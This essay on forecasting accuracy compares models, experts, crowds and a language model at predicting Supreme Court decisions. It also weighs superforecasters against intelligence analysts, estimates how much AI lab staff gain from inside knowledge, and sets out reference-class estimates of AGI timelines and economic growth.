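A majority of five decides a case, so a forecaster can get the outcome right while misjudging four of the nine votes. In the *Howsam* case, about whether an arbitration claim came too late, the model predicted a 5–4 reversal. The Supreme Court Forecasting Project records that the Court reversed 8–0, with O'Connor not taking part, so the model got the outcome right but half the votes wrong. The three experts got more votes right (five, six and all eight), but they also predicted reversal, so they did no better than the model on the outcome.

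In a dispute over the fees Michigan charged trucking companies, the model again predicted a 5–4 reversal, and the Court reversed 9–0. Two of the three experts predicted a 9–0 reversal, while the third expected the Court to affirm 6–3. Across these two cases, the model correctly predicted both outcomes but only 9 of the 17 votes.

When the Court is closely divided, an expert can do better on votes than on outcomes. Suppose an expert predicts eight of the nine votes correctly but is wrong about O'Connor, whose vote decides the case. The expert scores 89% on votes but gets the outcome wrong.

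Something like this seems to have happened in 2002. The experts did best on the most liberal and most conservative justices and worst on those in the middle. They found O'Connor hardest to predict, and the model did considerably better on her. It also did better on Anthony Kennedy, another justice near the centre, and on Chief Justice William Rehnquist. The experts were most accurate on votes that seldom changed the result. Most had reported that the justices' ideology was important to their forecasts, but ideology is least informative about a justice in the middle.

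The 59.1% understates how much these experts knew about the Court. They got 67.9% of votes right, while always guessing reversal would have been right for 57% of votes over those 35 terms. But a client usually wants to know who will win, and the experts' knowledge did not help them predict that.

### Cases in which legal knowledge helped

The experts clearly did better in one area, judicial power. These cases mostly concern narrow points of court procedure that interest few people outside the legal system. In *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete*, an employer wanted to move a lawsuit from a state court to a federal one, and the Court had to decide whether the wording of a statute prevented this. The model predicted a 5–4 reversal. All three experts predicted that the Court would affirm 9–0, and it did.

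The legal scholar Suzanna Sherry argued that results like this show the law still matters in the Court's decisions. Epstein's *Introduction to the Symposium* quotes her as saying that the experts "swept the field" in these procedural cases and outpredicted the model on every justice. The model did particularly well in civil rights and criminal procedure, where politics may matter more.

There were only eight judicial power cases, so the result is suggestive at best. It fits psychologists' findings on broken-leg cues, the decisive facts that a formula leaves out. The wording of a statute can settle a case, and a specialist can recognise when it does. If the pattern held, the best forecaster would use the model for most cases and an expert for procedural ones. That choice could follow a fixed rule based on the area of law.

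Another commentator, the political scientist Gregory Caldeira, would have been astonished if the model had lost, given the earlier research on formulas and judgment. He suspected that less knowledgeable people would have made fewer mistakes than the experts, because they might have paid more attention to information that conflicted with their beliefs about the law.

### A model for two centuries of cases

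Martin and colleagues warned that the result might not hold in other terms. They planned to continue forecasting, and Washington University's *Supreme Court decisions predicted by online computer program* announced forecasts for most of the important cases in the next term. But their model depended on the same nine justices remaining on the Court. Rehnquist died in 2005 and O'Connor retired soon afterwards, and patterns in their past votes could not predict how their successors would vote.

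Katz and colleagues wanted a model that would keep working despite such changes. They used a random forest and gave it far more information, including each justice's past rate of reversal and dissent. For each term from 1816 on, they trained it only on earlier terms and then used it to predict the new one. It got 70.2% of case outcomes and 71.9% of votes right.

Predicting whichever result had been more common over the previous ten terms would have got 67.5% of the outcomes right. The model's advantage of 2.7 percentage points is real over 28,000 cases, but it amounts to about two extra correct predictions in a term of 70. The advantage disappeared after John Roberts became chief justice in 2005, as the model's record worsened relative to both the ten-term rule and always predicting reversal. Katz and colleagues could not tell whether the Court had changed in some lasting way.

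### The FantasySCOTUS crowd

FantasySCOTUS, an online contest launched in 2009, came close to testing Caldeira's idea about less knowledgeable forecasters. Anyone can enter and predict the justices' votes for points and sometimes prizes. The law professor Josh Blackman, who founded the contest, reports in *My New Article* (2011) that the top three players in the first season got 75.7% of cases right, against 75% for the 2002 model. This is weak evidence, because the cases were different and the top three players in any large contest are likely to have been lucky as well as good.

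In *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions*, Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017) later analyzed predictions from all 7,284 participants, covering 425 cases from the 2011 to 2016 terms. Most people played for only one term, and only six people played in all six terms. They tested more than 275,000 ways of combining the predictions. Some counted everyone equally, while others included only people who had predicted enough cases or had a good enough record. To avoid hindsight, each method could use only results already known when the Court decided a case.

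The best method got 80.8% of cases right. That was the highest of a very large number of scores, so some of its accuracy is probably luck, and nobody could have known in 2011 which method would do best. But Katz and colleagues also looked at the whole range of methods and found that crowds reliably did better than always predicting reversal.

This doesn't vindicate Caldeira, because the crowd included lawyers as well as novices, and many of the methods deliberately favoured people with a good record. Pooling probably helped too, since taking a majority among two or three experts in 2002 would have raised their accuracy by about five points. Picking people by their past scores may matter as much. The organisers in 2002 couldn't do this because they had no record of how accurately anyone predicted cases, so they chose experts by publications, experience and reputation.

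### A language model against the crowd

Until recently, crowds predicted the Court's decisions better than any algorithm. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) tried to change that with a large language model. He further trained Llama 3.1 on the Court's cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms, using inputs from the lower court's decision, the briefs and the oral argument transcript. He then tested it on the 2024 term, which began after Llama 3.1 was released.

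He also reran the older models on that term, so for once the forecasters can be compared on the same cases:

| Forecaster, 2024 term | Case outcomes right | Votes right |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict reversal | 73% | 65% |
| 2002 method, refitted to recent cases | 72% | 68% |
| Random forest of Katz and colleagues, without information on timing | 73% | 68% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 76% | about 80% |
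| Stiglitz's language model | 82% | 74% |

The two older methods predicted outcomes no better than always predicting reversal. Stiglitz had to simplify the 2002 method because the current justices had sat together for only two earlier terms, but the result still makes the original 75% accuracy look less impressive. The random forest used many more facts about each case, but they barely improved its predictions.

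The crowd beat the baseline by 15 points in predicting justices' votes but by only 3 points, or about two cases, in predicting outcomes. As with the experts in 2002, much of what it knew about individual justices did not help it predict who would win.

The language model was more accurate on case outcomes than on individual votes. It gives a probability for each vote, and Stiglitz combined these by simulating each case many times and counting how often reversal won a majority. If each of nine justices has a 60% chance of voting to reverse and they vote independently, the chance of a majority for reversal is 73%. Justices influence one another and vote in blocs, so the gain is smaller in practice, but moderately accurate predictions of votes can still produce a more accurate prediction of the outcome. This only works if the probabilities are about right, and Stiglitz found that they were fairly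 well calibrated. Their Brier score was 0.17, compared with 0.23 for giving every vote the term's average chance of reversal, about 65%.

The Court decided fewer than 60 cases in the 2024 term, so the language model's lead over the crowd was three or four cases. A forecaster who is right 76% of the time in the long run would, by luck, get 82% or more in about one in five terms of that size. Stiglitz mentions a separate study of the 2023 term by Amit Haim and colleagues, who simply prompted several general-purpose language models for predictions. Those models got between 76% and 82% of cases right, slightly behind the crowd that year. With one close result in each direction, it is too early to say whether language models or the crowd predict better.

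The test may also be flawed because Stiglitz used other advanced language models to pick out the important features of the filings. If any of these models had been trained on text written after the decisions, the features they picked out could have contained hints about the results. Forecasts published before the decisions would avoid this problem, and Stiglitz has since begun to post some.

### What oral argument adds

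The language model had to make its forecast as soon as the oral argument ended, while FantasySCOTUS players can revise their predictions until the Court announces its decision, often months later. In the meantime, they can read commentary and learn from how long the Court is taking. Katz and colleagues noted in their 2016 paper that in three recent terms, nearly all of the ten fastest decisions were unanimous. The crowd's extra time makes the language model's lead on outcomes more impressive and may explain some of the crowd's lead on votes.

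The experts in 2002 had even less information, because they made their forecasts before the argument. Linda Greenhouse, who covered the Court for the *New York Times*, waited until after the argument and did much better. She made predictions in 16 of her 27 reports on that term's cases, relying heavily on what the justices had said at the argument. Epstein counts 12 of them as right, 2 as wrong and 2 as partly right. That matches the model's 75%, but the model had to predict every case, while Greenhouse could decline to predict cases she found hard to call.

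Political scientists have often dismissed oral argument as having little effect on the result. To test whether it helps with prediction, Stiglitz trained one version of his model with the transcripts and another without them. The version with transcripts was notably more accurate overall. The transcripts helped a great deal with Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Sonia Sotomayor and hardly at all with Samuel Alito, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett. A justice's questions may only reveal a view she already held, so this doesn't show that the arguments change anyone's mind.

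Human forecasters correctly predicted 59% of outcomes in 2002 and between 76% and 81% in the later contests, but we can't tell from these figures how much it helped to pool many people's predictions and how much it helped to hear the oral argument first. Separating the two effects would require asking the same crowd for predictions both before and after the argument.

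## How much private information helps: intelligence analysts and AI laboratory staff

The legal experts who tried to predict Supreme Court decisions had the same public documents as everyone else. Intelligence analysts can also read intercepted messages, and employees of an AI company can try a new model months before its release. This private information ought to make their forecasts more accurate. The best-known evidence on how much it helps comes from a US government forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. The results suggest that access to secrets helped analysts less than one might expect, but they don't support the common claim that talented amateurs beat the CIA by 30%.

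### The Good Judgment Project

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran the tournament to find better ways to forecast world events. It chose five teams from universities and industry, according to Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions?* Volunteers estimated the probability of events, such as doctors finding polonium in Yasser Arafat's remains, and each team looked for the best way to combine the estimates.

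The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. IARPA had asked teams to beat the crowd's plain average by 20% in the first year and 50% in the fourth, targets it considered ambitious. Tetlock (2015) says in *Edge Master Class 2015* that the project beat the fourth-year target in its first year and every year after.

The project attracted good forecasters and had many of them work in teams. It also gave them about an hour of training on common biases and the use of comparison classes, so it was partly training in the outside view. Tetlock says the training improved accuracy by about 10% over a year. In the second year, the project put its most accurate 2%, 60 people, into five teams of 12, as Edge's *A Short Course in Superforecasting* describes. These were the first superforecasters, generalists with a proven record in forecasting tournaments.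 One of them, Bill Flack, was a retired irrigation specialist from Nebraska.

The intelligence agencies had meanwhile set up their own prediction market on a classified network. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens, so a contract that pays $1 and trades at $0.60 implies a forecast of about 60%. The agencies' market used points instead of money. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made roughly 190,000 forecasts on it before its funding ran out in 2020. One official interviewed for the paper estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited the market.

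### Where the 30% claim came from

The claim first appeared in David Ignatius's Washington Post column *More Chatter Than Needed* on 1 November 2013. Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts "who could read intercepts and other secret data." His source was an unnamed participant in the project.

By 2015 the comparison was with the classified prediction market rather than the average analyst. Tetlock said that the Good Judgment Project had beaten that market by 25% or 30%, and that he could discuss the result only because Ignatius had already published it. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, "30% better" in these comparisons seems to mean a Brier score that is 30% lower, such as 0.14 instead of 0.20.

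The evidence usually cited for the claim is an unpublished study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament at IARPA, and his colleagues. They compared the classified market with the Good Judgment Project on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market.

This can't be where Ignatius got his figure. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler point out that fewer than 20% of those questions had closed when his column appeared. Both work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project. They don't know what Ignatius had seen, but suggest it may have been results from the previous year.

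Goldstein and his colleagues also did not test superforecasters on their own. The pool contained a few dozen superforecasters and thousands of ordinary volunteers. In a 2017 paper with colleagues, Mellers and Tetlock had described the study as showing that superforecasters beat analysts, and Good Judgment has since corrected similar wording on its website. No published study compares superforecasters directly with analysts who had classified access.

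### How pooling works

The project's best method and the classified market combined people's forecasts differently, which can change a score a great deal. The project's method used log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so a probability of 75% gives odds of 3 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are 0 for an event with a probability of 50% and infinite for an event that is certain.

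Suppose three forecasters give an event probabilities of 60%, 70% and 90%.

1. Convert each probability *p* to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). This gives 0.41, 0.85 and 2.20.
2. Take the average, which is 1.15. Converted back, that is a probability of 76%, slightly above the ordinary average of 73%.
3. Multiply the average by a number greater than 1 to push it away from 50%. With a multiplier of 2, it becomes 2.30.
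4. Convert the result back to a probability, which is 91%.

The third step, called extremizing, makes the pooled forecast higher than any of the three individual ones. Tetlock justifies this with a thought experiment about the search for Osama bin Laden. Several advisers each tell President Obama that there is a 75% chance that bin Laden is in a particular compound. If they have all seen the same evidence, the president has in effect heard one opinion, and he should believe 75%. But if one has satellite images, another has decoded messages and a third has spies on the ground, the chance must be higher than 75%, because each adviser is unaware of the others' evidence, which points the same way.

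How much higher the combined forecast should be depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. In an example from Edge, three forecasters put the chance that Italy stays in the euro zone at 70%, for different reasons, and the project's algorithm turns this into 90%, which amounts to multiplying the log odds by about 2.6. If the three had started from even odds and found entirely separate evidence, the right multiplier would be 3, and the answer would be 93%. If they had all read the same article, the multiplier would be 1, and the answer would stay at 70%. The project estimated its multipliers from earlier questions whose outcomes it knew.

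Extremizing can improve a score considerably without any new information. In the first example, suppose that events with a pooled forecast of 76% actually happen 91% of the time. Forecasting 91% instead of 76% then lowers the expected Brier score from 0.104 to 0.082, about a fifth. If the crowd was already well calibrated, extremizing makes the expected score worse. Moving from 76% to 91% helps only if such events happen more than about 83% of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts.

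Superforecasters gain little from extremizing because they have already shared their information within their teams. Tetlock says that extremizing the wider crowd's pooled forecast made it almost as accurate as the superforecasters' in many cases.

### How much of the gap was due to pooling

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), a review of the evidence by the research consultancy Arb, argues that the pooling method probably accounts for part of the 34.7%. The project's best method, All Surveys Logit, used several steps that the classified market did not: it took the latest forecasts from selected volunteers, gave more weight to those with better records, more expertise and better results on psychological tests, and then extremized the result.

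The Good Judgment Project also ran an ordinary prediction market, which allows a fairer comparison. IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), by two of Arb's researchers, puts the amateurs' advantage in such a comparison at 10%, which is not statistically significant.

| Good Judgment forecasts | Accuracy compared with the classified market |
|---|---|
| Average of the forecasters | Notably worse |
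| Prediction market | About the same (10% better, not significant) |
| All Surveys Logit | 34.7% better |

The volunteers in all three rows were similar and had similar public information, yet the result went from a clear loss to a large win. An algorithm of this kind might have improved the analysts' forecasts just as much, but nobody tried it.

A 2019 study of traders on geopolitical questions, *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, supports Arb's argument. Before each trade, participants had to state how likely they thought the event was. When the researchers pooled these estimates with an algorithm, the pooled forecast was at least as accurate as the market price. Combining the pooled forecast with the price gave significantly more accurate forecasts than the price alone, so the traders knew things that the price did not reflect.

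The comparison also had smaller problems. Goldstein and his colleagues chose All Surveys Logit after seeing how well each method had done, although they reported that several others came within 2% of it. They also averaged each question's Brier score over the days it was open. If an event happens early, its question closes early and each of those days counts for more, so a forecaster can gain by overstating the chance of anything that might happen before the deadline. Survey forecasters had this incentive because the project rewarded them by this score, but traders in both markets did not.

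Good Judgment can partly answer this with results from the tournament's fourth year, when it ran a prediction market for superforecasters only. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler report that this market was about as accurate as All Surveys Logit on the same questions. If that had also been true a year earlier, a superforecaster market would have beaten the classified market by a wide margin without any special algorithm. But the project had chosen its superforecasters from thousands of people by their past scores, while any analyst could join the classified market. A win would therefore show the value of choosing people by their record, but it would be little evidence about how much classified information helps.

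The near tie between the two ordinary markets is the best evidence on how much classified information helps, since access to it should have put the analysts ahead and apparently didn't. But we can't tell whether the analysts were using that access. Christian Ruhl, who has studied government forecasting, noted in reply to Arb's review that an expert on the Horn of Africa may have been forecasting the price of the rouble. There may also have been no relevant classified information for many of the questions.

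*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared the classified market with the agencies' written reports, both produced by people with classified access. The reports expressed likelihood in words, so five analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. The market was more accurate than these estimates. Reading the reports also didn't, on average, make the five analysts' own forecasts more accurate.

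Mandel (2019) doubted the study's findings in a commentary, *Too soon to tell*. The readers who were better forecasters themselves also found more accurate forecasts in the reports (a correlation of 0.98), so the scores may have measured the readers' forecasting ability rather than the reports' accuracy. This is hard to rule out with only five readers.

### When secrets do help

Private information clearly mattered in forecasting Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. IFP notes that US intelligence was describing the risk of an invasion as "notable" in early December 2021 and later as "very high". Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, didn't put the risk above 50% until mid-February. On 18 February, six days before the invasion, they gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter Kyiv.

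This example was chosen because the agencies were right, so it doesn't show how often they are. But secrets would plausibly help here, because the outcome depended on a decision by a few people in Moscow, and evidence of their plans worked like a broken-leg cue. In Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of 'Superforecasters'*, Good Judgment's Warren Hatch says that his forecasters add little when political decisions rest on classified data.

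### What AI laboratory staff learn early

Nobody has run a tournament between AI company employees and outsiders that isolates the value of private information. The most careful attempt to quantify it is an informal estimate in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* by Buck Shlegeris (2026), who works at Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to keep advanced AI systems under control. He compares the knowledge he would get from a job at a leading AI company, with the usual access, to a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise know some number of months from now. His median guess is that the two would be equally useful if the crystal ball saw 2.5 months ahead.

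This figure is one researcher's opinion about what would help him make AI safer, not a measured advantage in forecasting. He says he is unsure of it, although the AI company staff he asked gave a similar median answer. He is also unusually well informed, because he talks to laboratory researchers all the time and sometimes hears what sound like leaks, so the figure would presumably be higher for a professor who relies on published papers.

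Shlegeris thinks the most valuable private information concerns safety work. Staff know how their company trains its models to behave, what goes wrong and how the company fixes it. Little is public, for example, about how the leading companies do character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. Staff can also judge which of their colleagues would make good decisions under pressure. This information matters a lot to a safety researcher, but much less to someone forecasting next year's benchmark scores.

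Shlegeris ranks knowledge of what new models can do second, though it is probably what most forecasters would want. OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it in March 2023. It kept o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for about ten months before releasing it in September 2024. During those periods, OpenAI's staff had good reason to expect faster progress than outsiders did. Shlegeris believes such delays have become rare because competition pushes companies to release models soon after testing them. Even when Anthropic held back its Mythos model, the company published test results a month after its staff began using the model.

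He ranks technical methods last. His best example is the Chinchilla scaling results, which showed how to divide a fixed amount of computing between making a model larger and training it on more data. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew about the results before Google DeepMind published them in 2022, and he says they would have been useful for predicting progress. He also thinks OpenAI learned well before outsiders that scaling up trial-and-error training on long tasks would not by itself produce enormous gains. That would have led its staff to expect slower progress, so inside knowledge doesn't always lead people to forecast earlier dates.

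Shlegeris doubts that the companies have many secrets of this kind left, because open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, aren't far behind. But, as he partly concedes, developers of open-weight models often train them on the outputs of the leading models, so they can come close in performance without discovering the companies' methods.

Employees may also know less than outsiders imagine. They learn their own company's secrets but not its competitors', and companies keep some projects from most of their staff. Shlegeris guesses that a technical employee knows more than half of what the chief executive knows and a well-connected outsider doesn't.

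### When laboratory staff were surprised

Two of his examples show the limits of inside access. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the public's reaction seems to have surprised even the people who had built it. They knew the model better than anyone, but its success depended on how millions of users would respond. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model, which was much better than most staff at the American laboratories had expected. They had private information about their own models but little about DeepSeek's.

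Private information may even make some forecasts worse. People who believe their company has the only workable method have less reason to follow research elsewhere. Insiders may also overestimate what their competitors know. Shlegeris has heard that while OpenAI was keeping its work on reasoning models secret, it wrongly assumed that the other companies already knew how to build them.

### Bets on release dates

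Staff should have their clearest advantage in predicting when their own company will release a model, and people can now bet on this. In the week before 11 December 2025, a handful of accounts on the prediction market Polymarket bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000, according to The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* (2025). Bets on Google have also raised suspicions of insider trading. Technology companies that already forbid employees to trade shares on confidential information have been making sure their rules also cover prediction markets.

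The winning bets don't prove that anyone at OpenAI placed them. Many people bet on release dates, so some are bound to win, and reporters look at the winners afterwards. The evidence would be stronger if the same accounts kept winning bets on one company's releases but did no better than other bettors on other questions.

If employees are betting, their purchases push up a price that anyone can see, which reduces their advantage over outsiders. An outsider who checks the market a few days before a release may learn nearly as much as the employees knew. The public could not see prices on the intelligence agencies' market, which was on a classified network.

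### The next release and the next five years

An employee who knows that her company will release a model on Thursday can answer a question about this month almost perfectly, but that knowledge helps her very little in predicting what AI will be able to do in 2031. Taken literally, a 2.5-month advantage would give her the answer to any question that closes within ten weeks. For a question that closes in five years, it would turn a 60-month forecast into a 57.5-month one, about 4% shorter.

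Skill at forecasting may be worth more than private information. Tetlock reports that superforecasters were as accurate about 400 days before an outcome as ordinary forecasters were at about 80 days, an advantage of more than ten months. Tetlock's figure comes from scored forecasts about world politics, while Shlegeris's is a guess about usefulness to safety work, so the two measure different things. Still, a company that wanted good long-range forecasts might gain more by identifying which employees forecast well than an outsider would gain by taking a job there.

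The best forecasters may be people with both subject expertise and forecasting experience. IFP describes a project with 217 questions about infectious diseases, in which experienced forecasters were 3% more accurate than the average expert, and experts who also had forecasting experience were the most accurate. Arb's review suggests that expertise might help more in machine learning than in politics, because machine learning is more technical.

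Some private information also matters for long-range forecasts. Someone who knew about o1 in late 2023 knew that a new way of improving models worked, which affected what to expect for years afterwards. But outsiders learned the same thing in September 2024 and could then use it too. Learning about a method early gives employees a lasting advantage only if their company keeps finding new methods and keeps them secret. On long-range questions, employees also lack the quick feedback that makes expert intuition reliable, and they may have a financial interest in the answer. Laboratory leaders' public predictions, some of which can already be checked, are a better guide to how well they forecast on such questions than their having seen the next model.

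### Why the advantage could grow

Shlegeris expects the gap between staff and outsiders to shrink at first, as competition forces companies to release models quickly. He thinks it could then grow much larger if one company used its own AI systems to speed up its research and pulled clearly ahead. That company would have less reason to release its best models and could keep them for its own work. It might also sell finished applications that reveal little about the models behind them, and its staff might stop gossiping with outsiders.

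The same delay would also matter more if AI progress sped up, because more would happen during it. At four times today's pace, an outsider 2.5 months behind would be missing as much progress as someone who is ten months behind today. This would especially affect forecasters who rely on public trends, since the last public data point could be badly out of date before they saw it.

Laws could limit this. Shlegeris mentions California's SB 53, which requires companies to report every three months on the risks from models they use internally. The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, so officials there may learn about such models well before outside forecasters do.

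## Which past events AI progress should be compared with

Forecasters outside the AI companies can't see unreleased models, but they can look at how earlier technologies developed. To use this outside view, they must first choose a reference class, and AI belongs to many. It is a goal that a research field has pursued for decades, a general-purpose invention like electricity, and perhaps a change on the scale of the invention of farming. Predictions about AI also resemble the many failed prophecies of a new world. Each comparison leads to a different forecast. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

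Choosing which past events to use is hard even where the data are good. With the US Supreme Court, for example, recent terms and the full history lead to opposite predictions. Court forecasters learn within a year which record was more accurate, but someone forecasting when AI will match people at nearly everything may wait decades to find out.

### Estimating from decades of failure

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) took an outside view of when researchers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He deliberately ignores how AI systems work and how good they have become. Instead, he imagines a person who has been isolated since AI research began in 1956, and who has heard only how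 much effort went into the field each year and that nobody has built AGI yet. He then asks how likely this person should think AGI is in the coming years.

One answer uses a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Laplace assumed at the start that every possible success rate was equally likely. After *n* failures in a row, his rule puts the chance of success on the next attempt at 1/(*n* + 2). By the end of 2020, AI researchers had gone 64 years without building AGI, so the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021 and about a 20% chance by the end of 2036. But the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten, and ambitious projects rarely succeed that fast.

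Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year, 1/*c*. (In Laplace's rule, *c* is 2.) After *n* years without success, the chance for the next year is 1/(*n* + *c*), on his preferred assumption about how quickly failure should lower it. The chance of failing next year is then (*n* + *c* − 1)/(*n* + *c*), the chance of failing again the year after is (*n* + *c*)/(*n* + *c* + 1), and so on. Multiplying these fractions cancels everything except the first numerator and the last denominator. The chance of success at some point in the next *k* years is therefore

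*k* / (*n* + *c* + *k* − 1)

Davidson's central value for *c* is 300, which means a 50% chance of success within the first 299 years. If the count starts in 1956, the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 is 16 / (64 + 300 + 16 − 1) = 16/379, or 4.2%.

The value of *c* comes from reference classes. He used four, and considers the evidence from all of them fairly weak:

| Reference class | What he takes from it | *c* | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
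|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | Optimistic: 50% succeed within 50 years | 50 | 12% |
| | Conservative: 25% succeed within 100 years | 300 | 4.2% |
| | Lower limit: 3% succeed within 100 years | 3,000 | 0.5% |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | First-year chance below 1/100 | over 100 | under 8.9% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | First-year chance below 1/130 | over 130 | under 7.7% |
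| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 solved per year | 170 | 6.4% |

Switching from the conservative reading of the first class to mathematical conjectures raises the forecast from 4.2% to 6.4%. Different readings of the first class alone give forecasts from 0.5% to 12%, so choosing a class doesn't settle the forecast either. Davidson also listed 11 successes of science and technology, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out fields that failed, so he had to allow for them by judgment. Without that adjustment, *c* would be about 76 and the chance by 2036 about 10%.

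He thinks the mathematical conjectures have the best data of any class but are the least relevant, since solving a conjecture probably isn't much like developing AGI. The technologies that changed society are more relevant, but he counts only two of them, and perhaps none had an impact comparable to AGI's.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives little support to the argument that AGI must be far off because researchers have failed to build it for so long. With *c* at 300, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Davidson points out that anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must be relying mainly on a belief that AGI was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

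The formula also takes no account of progress short of AGI. If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, *n* will be 70 and the chance for the remaining ten years will be 10/379, or 2.6%. The chance would be the same even if AI research had made no progress since 2020. Davidson accepts that he left out what some people consider the most important evidence: how close researchers are to AGI and how fast they are approaching it. He meant the result as a starting point for forecasters to adjust.

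The start date is open to argument too. Someone could start counting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since society began. With *c* still at 300, the chance by 2036 then falls from 4.2% to 0.2%. This count treats a year in ancient Egypt as equal to a year in a modern research field, so Davidson also tried weighting each year by its technological progress. With that weighting, the 7,000 or so years before 1956 count as only 139, and the chance rises to 3.1%.

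He also tried counting effort instead of years. In one version, each 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have done counts as one attempt. He estimates that the field has been growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole, so it makes more attempts per year than a typical field. This raises his central estimate from 4% to 8%. In another version, an attempt is a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system, and the estimate rises to 15%, partly because he gives weight to a later start date.

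Davidson combines all three versions with a 10% chance that AGI is impossible. His overall estimate is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (1% to 18%, depending on the inputs) and a 20% chance by 2100 (5% to 35%). He set the weights by intuition and says other people using his method would get different results.

Forecasts from semi-informative priors depend much more on the choice of *c* than on the idea of separate trials. A reader commenting on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a summary, called the method useless because nobody can say what a "first trial" at building AGI was. But if a forecaster chooses *c* so that the chance of success in the first 20 years is 10%, it makes almost no difference whether a trial lasts a month or a year. Davidson also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances in the early decades,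 but after a few decades their results were within a factor of two of the simple formula's.

### Three patterns in economic growth

Economic history is another source of reference classes, and here the forecasts differ even more. Income per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year for more than a century, which doubles it roughly every 35 years. Electricity, cars and computers all spread during that time without permanently changing the rate. Hanson observes in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) that growth in the world economy was also fairly steady from 1950 to 2003, and that no single technology changed it much. If AI belongs with these technologies, the natural forecast is that growth will continue at about the same rate.

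Hanson himself prefers a much longer record. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, combined estimates of population and output going back two million years. He found that a few periods of steady growth, each far faster than the one before, fitted the data well:

| Period | Time for the world economy to double | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
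| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| Transition to industry | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

Most inventions, including fire and writing, made no lasting difference to the economy's growth rate, but whatever lay behind farming and industry did. By Hanson's later estimates, growth sped up about 250 times with farming and about 60 times with industry. He wrote in IEEE Spectrum that if another transition followed the same pattern, the economy would soon double every week to month. Dividing the current doubling time of 15 years by those two factors gives a slower range of about three weeks to three months, which would still be faster than any growth on record.

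The record is much less informative about when this might happen. Hanson assumed that the industrial era would last for as many doublings as some earlier era. Depending on which era is used, his 1998 paper gives 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162 for the next transition, and his preferred version of the model gives 1976 or 1996. Three of these six dates had already passed when he wrote the paper.

The record of earlier transitions also doesn't show what would cause the next one. Hanson picks machine intelligence because about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so only something that replaces or greatly improves human labour could speed up the whole economy that much. This is an inside-view argument, and his forecast depends on it as much as on the earlier transitions.

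A third reading of the same history is that growth has been speeding up continuously. David Roodman takes this approach in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, using a model in which a larger economy tends to grow faster. Suppose an economy doubles in 100 years, then in 50, then in 25, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years, so output becomes infinite on a definite date. That can't happen, so a forecaster has to decide where to stop believing the curve. Hanson fitted a simple curve of this kind to his data, and it reached infinity in 2004. It also missed the historical figures by 10% on average, compared with 1.8% for his model of separate growth periods. In 1960, other researchers fitted such a curve to population, and it reached infinity early in the twenty-first century.

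Steady growth has the best recent record of the three, but it has failed badly before. In 1700, someone who extended the growth trend of the previous few thousand years would have expected the world economy to take about 900 years to double. The question is whether AI will cause a transition, and a forecaster who always predicts steady growth will miss every transition despite being right in most decades.

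Even people who accept Hanson's periods can get very different dates from them. A model reviewed by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, uses them to estimate an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a 21% chance by 2100. Hanson's own article suggests that a transition is overdue compared with the hunting and farming eras, or due by about 2075 compared with the growth of animal brains before humans.

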